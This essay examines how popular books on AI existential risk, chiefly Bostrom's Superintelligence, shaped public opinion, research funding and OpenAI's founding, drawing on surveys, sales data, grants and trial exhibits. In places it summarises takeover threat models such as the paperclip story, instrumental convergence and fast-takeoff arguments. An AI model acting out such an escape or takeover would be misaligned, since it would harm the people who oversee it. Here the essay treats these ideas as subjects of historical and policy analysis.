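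Few people hold all three views. In one survey that Cremer and Kemp cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Under Bostrom's early definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress could count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would put such a future in the same category as extinction by nuclear war. They also point out that the field depends heavily on a few rich donors. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by two billionaires, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, though not all of that work concerned existential risk.

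Ord answers that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future, so that nobody has to impose a vision now. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't identify the threats to their potential without some idea of what that potential is. For example, a transhumanist would see slowing technology as a terrible loss, even if someone else saw it as safety. They concede that most people would agree on avoiding extinction. This limits the force of their criticism, because people can object to a machine that kills everyone without having a theory of posthuman happiness. Their objection is stronger against the wider idea of lost potential, which depends on a view about which futures are good.

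Tegmark asked the public which future it wanted, but his respondents were self-selected. Cremer and Kemp would prefer representative surveys and deliberation by citizens. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* says that neither side of the usual debate adequately describes the harms AI may do in poorer countries. It mentions Kenya, where disinformation campaigns were already a problem before large language models.

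### Whether fear helps the companies

O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, argues that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. He says the claim that a godlike machine is inevitable lets executives present themselves as the only people responsible enough to make it, lets investors ignore normal measures of business, and makes ordinary regulation seem trivial. He credits Bostrom with organising incoherent fears into a rigorous framework, but also says Bostrom "laundered existential risk into respectable discourse".

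In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies, which defended themselves by asking for more evidence of harm. In his account, AI executives instead direct attention to harms that have not happened. He reports that American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the industry leaders' warning about extinction, then praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. He writes that she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act a few months later.

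In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reply that executives dominated policy debates in other industries too, usually by playing risks down. They cite whistleblowers who alleged in 2024 that OpenAI's employment agreements stopped staff from warning regulators about safety. They add that frightening politicians is a risky way to avoid regulation. One co-author works for Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, so the team is not entirely independent. Still, Kayser-Bril's timeline shows only that officials took up the idea. He offers no direct evidence that companies planned this, and a company's motive for warning of a danger can't show whether the danger is real.

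The charge of treating superintelligence as inevitable fits company statements better than the books. Bostrom gave a wide range of dates for human-level AI, and four of Tegmark's twelve futures contain no superintelligence. The charge still has some basis, because Russell rejected a ban in 2019 and *The Precipice* recommended research on aligned AGI rather than a halt. The positions have since moved closer together. O'Sullivan wants developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and suggests international limits on the most dangerous research. Ord now favours a moratorium on superintelligence, and Tegmark's institute campaigns for a ban.

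### The headline experiments

Researchers can test the claim about distraction, unlike the charges about ideology and power. If worry about extinction displaces worry about bias or lost jobs, people who have just read about extinction should be less concerned about those harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. They registered their hypotheses in advance. The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

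One group of participants read five headlines with short opening texts about the existential risks of AI, a second read five about its immediate harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact of each would be.

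The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines, in points on the scale shown. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| The same (1–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.31 |
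| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | not reported | not reported | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more plausible, but six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also went up. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

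The exception is Study 2's fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). Study 3 found a small rise, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and had each participant rate every statement. Its reported P-value implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which rules out a fall that large but not a slight one. The results therefore support the paper's title less well than its conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

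Study 3 partly replicated the first two. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review from September 2026, still relies on Hoes and Gilardi for evidence that individuals are not distracted from present harms, and it cites no replication by another team. It calls the wider question contested.

Reading five headlines is also much weaker exposure than reading a whole book. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, before and after the talk. Attending a book talk is closer to reading a book, but the survey measured changes in people's views of existential risk, which can't show whether their concern about other harms fell.

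A message test with 1,063 respondents suggests that the risk of extinction may not hold much public attention in the first place. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Attention, laws and money

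In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that as people in the United States, Italy and China became more worried about COVID-19 during the pandemic, they paid less attention to climate change but were no less worried about it. Hoes and Gilardi measured something closer to worry than to attention. Their control group read nothing, so they also did not test what happens when an editor runs a story about extinction instead of one about bias.

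Attention to present harms can grow even as its share of all attention to AI shrinks. Suppose a newspaper prints ten stories about AI each month, eight of them about present harms. If interest in superintelligence helps to double the total to twenty, with twelve about present harms, the paper prints four more stories about those harms, but their share falls from 80 to 60 per cent. Critics of talk about superintelligence could cite the lower share, and its defenders could cite the higher number of stories.

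American state legislatures have addressed present harms. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) sorts the year's AI bills by their main focus. Bills on frontier or foundation models, the most capable general systems, made up 2.9 per cent and those on AI safety 5.4 per cent. Employment accounted for 9.6 per cent, and high-risk automated decisions for 11.7 per cent. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* counts 301 bills on deepfakes, of which 68 (23 per cent) became law, compared with less than 11 per cent of AI bills overall.

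However, the number of bills is a poor measure of their strength. O'Sullivan and Swoboda's team both cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for opposite purposes. Swoboda's team notes that it covered bias, fraud and job losses. O'Sullivan accepts that it mentioned such matters but says its most forceful obligations fell on developers of very large models. Swoboda's team also relied on the California governor's veto of a bill about catastrophic risks, but that evidence is now out of date. IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* reports that California has since adopted rules on such risks, with New York close behind, and that legislators in six more states have introduced similar bills.

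Britain is a better example for the critics. Its government set up a taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, whose mandate O'Sullivan describes as centred on extreme and hypothetical risks. Swoboda and colleagues accept that Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit emphasised existential risk, but argue that international meetings naturally focus on global dangers. Neither side names a measure against present harms that Britain dropped as a result.

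Researchers may be able to test this better with the dataset used in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), which scores more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents on how fully they cover each of 24 types of AI risk. They could check whether coverage of discrimination fell as coverage of catastrophic risks rose. But the dataset typically leaves out general laws, so it might not show whether the labour protections that concern O'Sullivan were neglected.

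Risks are also hard to divide into present and future. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose their three main concerns for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). All three already exist in some form and could become much worse.

The evidence on funding is thin, but it doesn't suggest a collapse in support for work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after warnings of extinction had filled headlines that spring, the foundation gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current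 harms. Without talk of superintelligence, groups working on present harms might have received more money, or less because AI as a whole would have attracted less interest.

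## Sales, surveys, citations and reading lists

The University of Oxford reported in *AI*, a case study for a 2021 assessment of British research, that *Superintelligence* had sold over 250,000 copies and had been translated into 31 languages. Oxford wrote the case study to show the impact of its research, so it had a reason to make the sales figure sound impressive, but it also owns the book's publisher and was well placed to know the figure. Sales of 250,000 copies would average about 740 a week over the six and a half years to the end of 2020.

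The same case study also claims, with much weaker support, that the book "has reached over 7,000,000 people". The only numbers in it that add up to seven million are the view counts for Bostrom's TED talk in October 2020, about 4.8 million on TED's site and 2.2 million on YouTube. Some people will have watched twice or stopped after a minute, and watching a short talk is very different from reading a long, difficult book. Still, the talk had 28 views for every copy of the book sold, which suggests that far more people came across Bostrom's argument through the talk than through the book.

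### Bestseller lists

*Superintelligence* ranked 17th on the New York Times list of science bestsellers for August 2014. Oxford calls it a "New York Times bestseller", a phrase that can cover a modest place on a specialised list. Kirch (2014), in *‘Wolf in White Van’ Drives Ahead*, reported that a first novel entered Publishers Weekly's hardcover fiction list at number 16 that September with 4,171 copies sold. A similar rank among science books presumably requires selling fewer copies a week. But the rank may understate demand, because copies ran short around the launch and some orders arrived late.

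Tegmark's *Life 3.0* did better on a more competitive list, spending two weeks on the paper's hardcover nonfiction list and peaking at 11th. Penguin, its British publisher, advertises it as an international bestseller but gives no sales figure. A book's rank depends on how many copies it sells in a short period, so it is a poor guide to total sales. *Superintelligence* had sold a quarter of a million copies after six years, but its average of 740 a week would have been far too low for the fiction list that Kirch describes.

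Bulk orders and gifts also make demand for these books harder to measure. In 2022 *What We Owe the Future*, by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, reached seventh on the hardcover nonfiction list with a dagger beside its title, the newspaper's sign that some shops had reported bulk orders. Someone involved in the launch said that the bulk buyers included event organisers and student reading groups, and that their purchases were a minority of sales, but gave no figure. The records of the earlier books' rankings show no dagger, but some copies of those books were also given away. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours posts a free copy of Ord's *The Precipice* to anyone who joins its newsletter. Free copies may well reach keen readers, but they are weak evidence of how many people wanted the book enough to buy it.

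No reliable public sales total exists for *Life 3.0*, *The Precipice* or *The Alignment Problem*. *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian* (Hamilton, 2024) describes Christian's books as bestsellers and notes that the New York Times named *The Alignment Problem* among the five best books about AI. Christian's website lists the book as a finalist for a Los Angeles Times prize, but prizes reflect judges' opinions, and a book that sells few copies can win them.

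### Ratings as a rough substitute

Several books can at least be compared by their number of reader ratings. The table uses the counts from Goodreads' *Ai Alignment Books* page in May 2026, and the last column divides each count by the time since the book's publication.

| Book | Published | Ratings | Average out of 5 | Ratings per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 2014 | 21,402 | 3.85 | about 1,800 |
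| *Human Compatible* | 2019 | 5,071 | 4.04 | about 770 |
| *The Alignment Problem* | 2020 | 5,178 | 4.33 | about 920 |
| Chivers's book on the rationalists | 2019 | 429 | 3.83 | about 60 |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has about four times as many ratings as Russell's or Christian's book. Much of that lead comes from having been in print longer, and the ratio falls to roughly two to one when ratings are counted per year. The collected debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which covers some of the same ground, has 49 ratings. If ratings are any guide, going from a specialist's e-book to a trade book from a well-known press multiplied the audience several hundred times.

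Goodreads ratings give only a rough estimate of sales. Oxford's figure of 250,000 copies and the 21,402 ratings for Bostrom's book work out to nearly 12 copies per rating, which would mean about 60,000 copies each for Russell's and Christian's books. The true numbers could easily be half or double that, because the sales figure stops in 2020 while the ratings run to 2026, Goodreads users read mostly in English, and people who finish a difficult book may be more likely to rate it than people who abandon it.

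Interest in the subject has grown since these books came out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was published in September 2025 and had 7,046 ratings after about eight months, more than either Russell's or Christian's book had received in over five years. By then most readers had used a chatbot and no longer needed persuading that AI mattered.

Average ratings don't rank the books by quality, because a famous book attracts people who would not normally read philosophy, and some of them dislike it.

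### The press on *Superintelligence*

Newspaper critics mostly found *Superintelligence* difficult but worth reading. Clive Cookson, science editor of the Financial Times, found parts of it opaque but thought Bostrom had shown the risk to be large enough for society to start work on giving machines good values. Tom Chivers, who later wrote the book on the rationalists, called it "a hard read" in the Telegraph but recommended it. The Economist observed that Bostrom had to pile speculation on conjecture, but still judged the arrival of a second intelligent species worth hard thought, even if it was remote. Caspar Henderson was less enthusiastic in the Guardian, recalling that people had wrongly expected machines to overtake them since the 1960s, though he too advised against dismissing the possibility. Ronald Bailey of Reason was more favourable and found Bostrom's case for working on the control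 problem strong. Unlike the newspaper critics, the reviewer for the Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence thought the prose was clear. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a long New Yorker profile of Bostrom, Khatchadourian (2015) judged that Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to "a messy corpus of ideas" from the margins of academic life. Admirers were already comparing the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 warning about pesticides.

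These critics accepted that the question deserved attention, but none went as far as endorsing a forecast of doom. The press, unlike the specialists, was close to agreement that the question deserved attention.

### People who went into the field

According to Oxford's case study, dozens of readers said publicly that the book changed how they saw the risk. One wrote that it made them want to change fields and work on the control problem, though this doesn't show that they did. Dozens is a tiny fraction of 250,000 buyers, but most people never announce a change of mind. The university also selected comments that suited its case.

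There is better evidence about people who did end up working on such problems. From September to November 2020, Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funds much of this work, surveyed 217 people who were mostly doing or considering longtermist work, meaning work chosen for its effects on the long-run future. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, the foundation and its advisers invited people they knew and thought likely to do unusual good, with a preference for recent arrivals.

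Respondents rated 34 organisations, writings and meeting places on how much each had helped or hindered them. They could give the strongest rating in either direction to no more than three influences. Open Philanthropy turned the ratings into points and compared the totals with three other measures, including what people had listed in their own words before they saw the 34 names. Seven influences ranked near the top on every measure: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university effective altruism groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the moral philosopher Peter Singer. Bostrom also directed the Future of Humanity Institute.

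That is a strong result for a writer, but his share of the credit was small, as no influence received more than 10 per cent of the points. Books, blog posts and other writings together earned 20 to 30 per cent of the credit, and organisations earned 60 to 70 per cent. Another measure was based on the few biggest influences in each person's life and also counted conversations with particular people. Writings earned about 15 per cent on that measure and conversations about 30 per cent. Respondents also named the most important factors in their own words, and about 62 per cent of the 867 entries matched no particular person, organisation or piece of writing. Some respondents named a supportive family or an open-minded nature.

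The survey also treated "Nick Bostrom's works" as a single item, which includes his papers on existential risk and the value of the far future. Some of these are more than a decade older than *Superintelligence*, so we can't tell from the result how much of the credit belongs to the book.

Few of these people first encountered the ideas through Bostrom. Rose read and sorted all the respondents' accounts of how they first heard of effective altruism or related ideas, such as existential risk. Personal contact was the most common route, and about 36 per cent of the accounts involved a friend, partner or relative. School and university classes accounted for 4 per cent, or about nine people. This was more than Bostrom's work accounted for, which surprised Open Philanthropy. Some respondents came through Wait But Why, a popular blog with a long post on superintelligence that drew on Bostrom and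 Kurzweil, so they met some of Bostrom's ideas without having read his book.

Together, the two results suggest that people tended to read the book after someone or something else had introduced them to the subject, and that it then mattered a good deal to them. This is plausible for a demanding book from a university press, since a friend can explain the idea in five minutes but judging whether it holds up takes the whole book.

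The survey provides almost no information about the influence of the later books. The median respondent first came across the ideas around 2015, and Rose thinks most of the influence it recorded dates from 2015 to 2018. *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice* came out after that period, and *The Alignment Problem* came out while the survey was still open.

### Why the successes can't show cause

Rose acknowledges that the survey consists mainly of success stories. It left out people who read the same books and did something else, and people whom the books put off. Such a survey can make a book look influential even if it had no effect. Suppose 2,000 people are curious about the future of technology, and 1,600 of them read *Superintelligence* because it is the best-known book on the subject. If reading it changes nobody's plans, and 5 per cent of readers and non-readers alike go into the field,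 a survey of those 100 entrants will find that 80 have read the book, and many of them may sincerely credit it.

Suppose the book puts people off, so that only 2.5 per cent of its readers enter the field. A survey of the field would then include 40 readers and 20 non-readers, so two-thirds would still have read the book. If the book instead doubled the original rate, the share would rise to 89 per cent. A large majority of people in the field could therefore have read the book whether it recruits people, has no effect or drives them away. Distinguishing these cases would require tracking the readers who did not enter the field.

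The foundation asked people whether something else would have had a similar effect if a given influence had been missing, but respondents could only guess. The survey was not anonymous to the foundation, which funded some of the organisations on the list, so respondents had a reason to be polite. The instructions invited criticism, however, and some respondents offered it. They were more often negative about organisations and writings with ties to the rationalist community than about the rest.

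The survey does show that many people whom a major funder considered promising regarded Bostrom's writing as one of the things that had helped them most. This is narrower than the claim that his work built the field, but it gives that claim some support, since the claim would be hard to maintain if almost nobody had mentioned him.

### What AI researchers made of it

The people in Open Philanthropy's survey were already sympathetic, but AI researchers as a profession were much less so at first. Khatchadourian wrote in 2015 that the people who saw no problem in AI tended to work in AI, and that many prominent researchers found Bostrom's basic views implausible or a distraction. He quoted one leading researcher who said he worried about the problem no more than about overpopulation on Mars.

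Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to put a number on this in 2016. Bostrom had relied partly on a survey of experts that he ran with Vincent Müller, who later became one of his critics. Only 31 per cent of the people they approached had answered it, but at a conference on AGI the figure was 64 per cent, and that group tended to expect human-level machines sooner. Etzioni went instead to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a rank for distinguished researchers, and asked when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 who replied:

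| Answer | Share | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Etzioni had missed the reason for the book's impact, which was its explanation of the danger rather than its survey data. Russell had taken part in the poll himself and answered "more than 25 years", so he was one of the 54 people whose answers supposedly showed that experts were unworried.

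Dafoe and Russell made the stronger case in this exchange. Etzioni asked when superintelligence would come, but his headline was about whether it would be dangerous. His third answer covers any date from 2041 on, so it fits someone who expects a catastrophe in 2045 as well as someone who expects a harmless machine in 2500. It also fits Bostrom's own wide range of dates. The poll is reasonable evidence that few senior researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence soon, and the 20 who answered "never" did reject one of Bostrom's premises. The views of the 113 fellows who did not reply are unknown.

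In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. This doesn't show that the books changed researchers' minds, because the earlier poll asked a different question. AI had also improved so much in the meantime that many of them might have started to worry without reading any of the books.

For their pilot study *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in Britain about what they read for pleasure. They found that literature played a part in what people chose to research, their choice of career, the formation of communities, how they explained science to others, ethical thinking, and how they imagined future societies. This makes it more plausible that a book could steer a researcher's career. But twenty interviews are too few to show how often that happens, and an interest in novels isn't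 evidence that any of the researchers had read Bostrom.

### Citations and teaching

Citation counts give some measure of scholarly attention, but they count criticism and praise equally. Christiano and colleagues cited *Superintelligence* as a motive for their work on backflips, while Thorstad cites Bostrom to disagree with him. Both citations add one to the total, but only the first suggests that the book shaped what engineers did. Citation counts also miss much of the early debate, which Khatchadourian found taking place on blogs and in the popular press rather than in academic journals. A single paper that explains what its authors took from a book is therefore often better evidence than many passing references.

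Textbooks reach students who would never read a popular book on AI risk. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook mentioned Yudkowsky's ideas before any of the five main books existed. In the fourth edition, in 2020, they went much further and dropped the assumption that a machine's objective is fixed and known to it, a change Russell had urged in *Human Compatible* the year before. This may be the most important way any of these books reached future engineers. It is limited evidence that other teachers agreed with Russell, because he was putting his own view into his own textbook.

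About nine respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey first encountered effective altruism or related ideas in a class. All but one did so in a philosophy class, including two in Singer's course at Princeton, and the other did so in a computer science class. Most respondents had finished their studies before Russell's new edition came out, so the survey is weak evidence of what computer science students learn now.

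In August 2022 Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI asked its social media followers for the best books on AI. The eleven general titles in the resulting list, Stanford HAI's *AI Book Recs* (2022), include *Human Compatible*, *The Alignment Problem* and *Life 3.0*, together with Mitchell's sceptical guide and Markoff's history. *Superintelligence* and *The Precipice* are missing, although Bostrom's book has far more readers on Goodreads than Russell's or Christian's. The institute's followers may have preferred books about systems people already use, or may have thought *Superintelligence*, then eight years old, too familiar to mention. A recommendation also doesn't prove that anyone had read the book, since the list includes Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which did not come out until 2024.

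## What documents, testimony and donations show about influence on leaders

Open Philanthropy mostly surveyed people who might work on AI risk. The much smaller group of readers who could fund such work or start AI companies left dated posts, emails, grant pages and sworn testimony. What a person said at the time is better evidence of a book's influence than what they said years later, and both are better evidence than the fact that an event followed publication.

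| Date | Event | Evidence that a book mattered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | Elon Musk recommends *Superintelligence* on Twitter | Stated at the time |
| January 2015 | AI researchers meet in Puerto Rico and issue an open letter | Inferred from timing |
| January 2015 | Musk gives $10 million for AI safety research | Inferred from timing; he cited the researchers' views |
| February 2015 | Sam Altman praises *Superintelligence* on his blog | Stated at the time |
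| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy adds $1,186,000 to Musk's programme | Stated in general terms: its background report uses Bostrom's argument |
| December 2015 | Altman, Musk and others launch OpenAI | Inferred from timing; Musk later named another cause |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy gives $5,555,550 for Russell's centre at Berkeley | The same background report |
| January 2017 | Researchers and executives meet at Asilomar, California | Inferred from timing |
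| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives OpenAI $30 million | The same background report |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy gives MIRI $3,750,000 | The same background report |

### Musk's ten million dollars

On 3 August 2014, about a month after *Superintelligence* came out, Musk tweeted that the book was "worth reading" and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprinted the tweet and a second in which Musk hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for a digital superintelligence.

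The posts show that Musk knew the book and wanted others to read it, but not that it changed his mind. He had already invested in Vicarious, a company trying to match human vision, language and movement, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* reports that he had voiced concern about AI since that investment. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* reports that he also recommended Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

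Musk and Bostrom were also both affiliated with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Bostrom sat on its board, and the centre publicised Musk's post in *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014). By January 2015 Musk was an adviser to the centre (CSER, 2015). He could therefore have learned the argument in conversation, as many respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey had.

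Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held its Puerto Rico conference from 2 to 5 January 2015, bringing together people who build AI and specialists in economics, law and ethics. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) explains that the organisers admitted no journalists and that nobody could share a speaker's words without permission. These rules encouraged candour, but they also make it hard to know how often Bostrom's book came up.

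Musk attended the conference, and on 15 January the Future of Life Institute announced his $10 million gift. He cited the open letter that followed the meeting as his reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in the announcement, reprinted in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. The institute's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) also credits the conference with helping to launch everything the institute achieved that year. The book may have made Musk more receptive or drawn researchers to the meeting, but the only evidence for either is the timing.

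### Who received the money

Musk's gift included $6 million for a first round of grants, at $2 million a year for three years. Nearly 300 applicants sought funding. Open Philanthropy helped review the proposals, with advice from Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy concluded that $6 million would leave good projects unfunded and added $1,186,000. In *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015), the Future of Life Institute announced that 37 winning teams would share about $7 million. The institute's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, puts the total awarded at $6.5 million.

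The recommendations included $1.5 million for Bostrom to set up a research centre on AI strategy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. That was about a fifth of the money available. Oxford and Cambridge would run the centre jointly. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on responses to smarter-than-human AI. Musk had recommended Bostrom's book eleven months earlier and was now helping to pay for his research, although a review panel had chosen the project.

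Most of the other grants went to narrower questions. Russell received about $340,000. A project at MIRI studied how to keep a superintelligence's interests aligned with human ones. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* mentions $136,000 for a study of human control over AI weapons. Other teams worked on machines that explain their decisions and on AI's economic effects.

Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of these projects would have found funding elsewhere. It also noticed that deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners, perhaps partly because several strong applicants from leading institutions had withdrawn. The first large donation after Bostrom's book therefore funded rather little work on deep learning, which came to dominate AI.

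### A foundation that used Bostrom's argument

Open Philanthropy, which began as a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, made AI risk a priority in March 2015. Its background report, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, retells Bostrom's paperclip factory story and notes that Russell had expressed similar concerns. This is the clearest case of a donor using Bostrom's reasoning in writing. It is less clear that the donor needed his book, because Bostrom had published the paperclip example in 2003, and Russell's *Human Compatible* did not come out until four years after the donor's decision.

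The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) records a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the centre under Russell's leadership. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell did not plan to announce such a centre without substantial new funding, because he had already committed most of his existing grants or soon would. *Human Compatible* came out three years after the centre opened, so the book can't have prompted the grant. The grant may have helped Russell develop some of the research in the book.

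Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years to the institute, an eighth of what the foundation had promised OpenAI seven months earlier.

### Altman, Musk and the founding of OpenAI

Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups, when he wrote *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015. In the post, he called *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic". He also repeated Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis and compared a machine that wipes people out to someone washing their hands, who kills bacteria without wishing them harm.

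Bill Gates also publicly recommended the book that year. Altman hoped Gates would be one of five people governing a new AI laboratory, and later hoped he would donate to it, but the emails about this don't mention what either man had read.

Altman responded to the danger in a way that Bostrom had not recommended. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In an email that June, he proposed a laboratory that would create the first general AI and treat safety as "a first-class requirement". The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) summarises the email, to which Musk replied, "Agree on all." Altman also had a letter about AI regulation in mind, but preferred to release it only once the laboratory was under way.

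Musk's emails show the same mixture of fear and rivalry. That November he suggested naming the laboratory Freemind, to contrast with what he saw as the "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach" of DeepMind, the AI company Google had bought in 2014. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term existential threat, "action should follow belief". The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015.

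Musk gave a simpler explanation in court in April 2026. He was suing OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, Altman and Microsoft, arguing that they had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission. According to Reuters' *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026), he testified that OpenAI exists because Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, had called him a "speciesist". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) explains the insult as meaning that Musk cared more about humans than about an AI that might be sentient. Fortune (2026) also reports that he attributed OpenAI's origins to the insult.

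Testimony given more than ten years later is weaker evidence than an email from the time, and Musk had a stake in the lawsuit. But the emails confirm that he and Altman feared Google's lead. The quarrel doesn't rule out some influence from the book, because anyone who accepts Bostrom's argument has more reason to be alarmed by a powerful rival who doesn't mind if machines replace people.

KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and that the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. The court did not have to decide where his fears came from. Russell, one of the books' authors, appeared at the trial, and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* lists him among the witnesses.

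### What the exhibits contain

None of the five main books appears in The Verge's summaries of the exhibits released by 1 May 2026, or in the founders' emails that OpenAI and the court had published by the end of 2024. Google and DeepMind, by contrast, come up in the emails year after year. The books' absence is only weak evidence against their influence, because most of the emails are about money, hiring and control, and people rarely explain in such messages where they first came across an idea.

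Bostrom's ideas did reach the founders by another route. Six days after OpenAI's launch, Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) on his blog, Slate Star Codex, attacking the plan to share AI widely. Musk and Altman hoped that many people with powerful AI could restrain any one villain who misused it. Alexander replied, on what he called a more Bostromian view, that he worried less about a villain than that nobody might be able to control the first superintelligence.

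In January 2016 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the post and warned that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarised the argument that if the takeoff were fast and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and Musk answered, "Yup."

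This exchange is better evidence of influence than anything in the founding emails. Less than a month after the launch, OpenAI's leaders were using an argument about takeoff to decide what to publish. But Bostrom did not invent the argument, and it reached them through a blog and a competitor. Sutskever also had a practical reason to stay open in the meantime, as it helped with recruitment.

### Did the warnings speed up the race?

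Bostrom wanted rival projects to cooperate, but his argument can encourage people to compete. If the first superintelligence may let its owner dominate the world, a reader who distrusts Google has a reason to try to build it first. Altman's email of May 2015 follows this reasoning, but not Bostrom's advice to cooperate.

Whether a new competitor makes the world safer depends on how much competition adds to the danger. Suppose a founder thinks that Google alone would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that his own laboratory would have a 10 per cent chance. If he enters the race and each is equally likely to win, the risk falls to 15 per cent. But competition may make both hurry, and if that adds more than five percentage points to each one's risk, his entry makes a catastrophe more likely. He is also a poor judge of the two original risks, since founders tend to trust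 themselves more than their rivals.

Money from people who feared AI mattered a great deal to OpenAI in its early years. Musk and Open Philanthropy appear to have supplied most of its income in 2017. According to the trial exhibits, Musk had given about $16 million that year by August. Open Philanthropy's grant was worth $10 million a year, and OpenAI's tax return shows about $33 million in revenue. The figures may not be exactly comparable, partly because some of Musk's gifts passed through another nonprofit.

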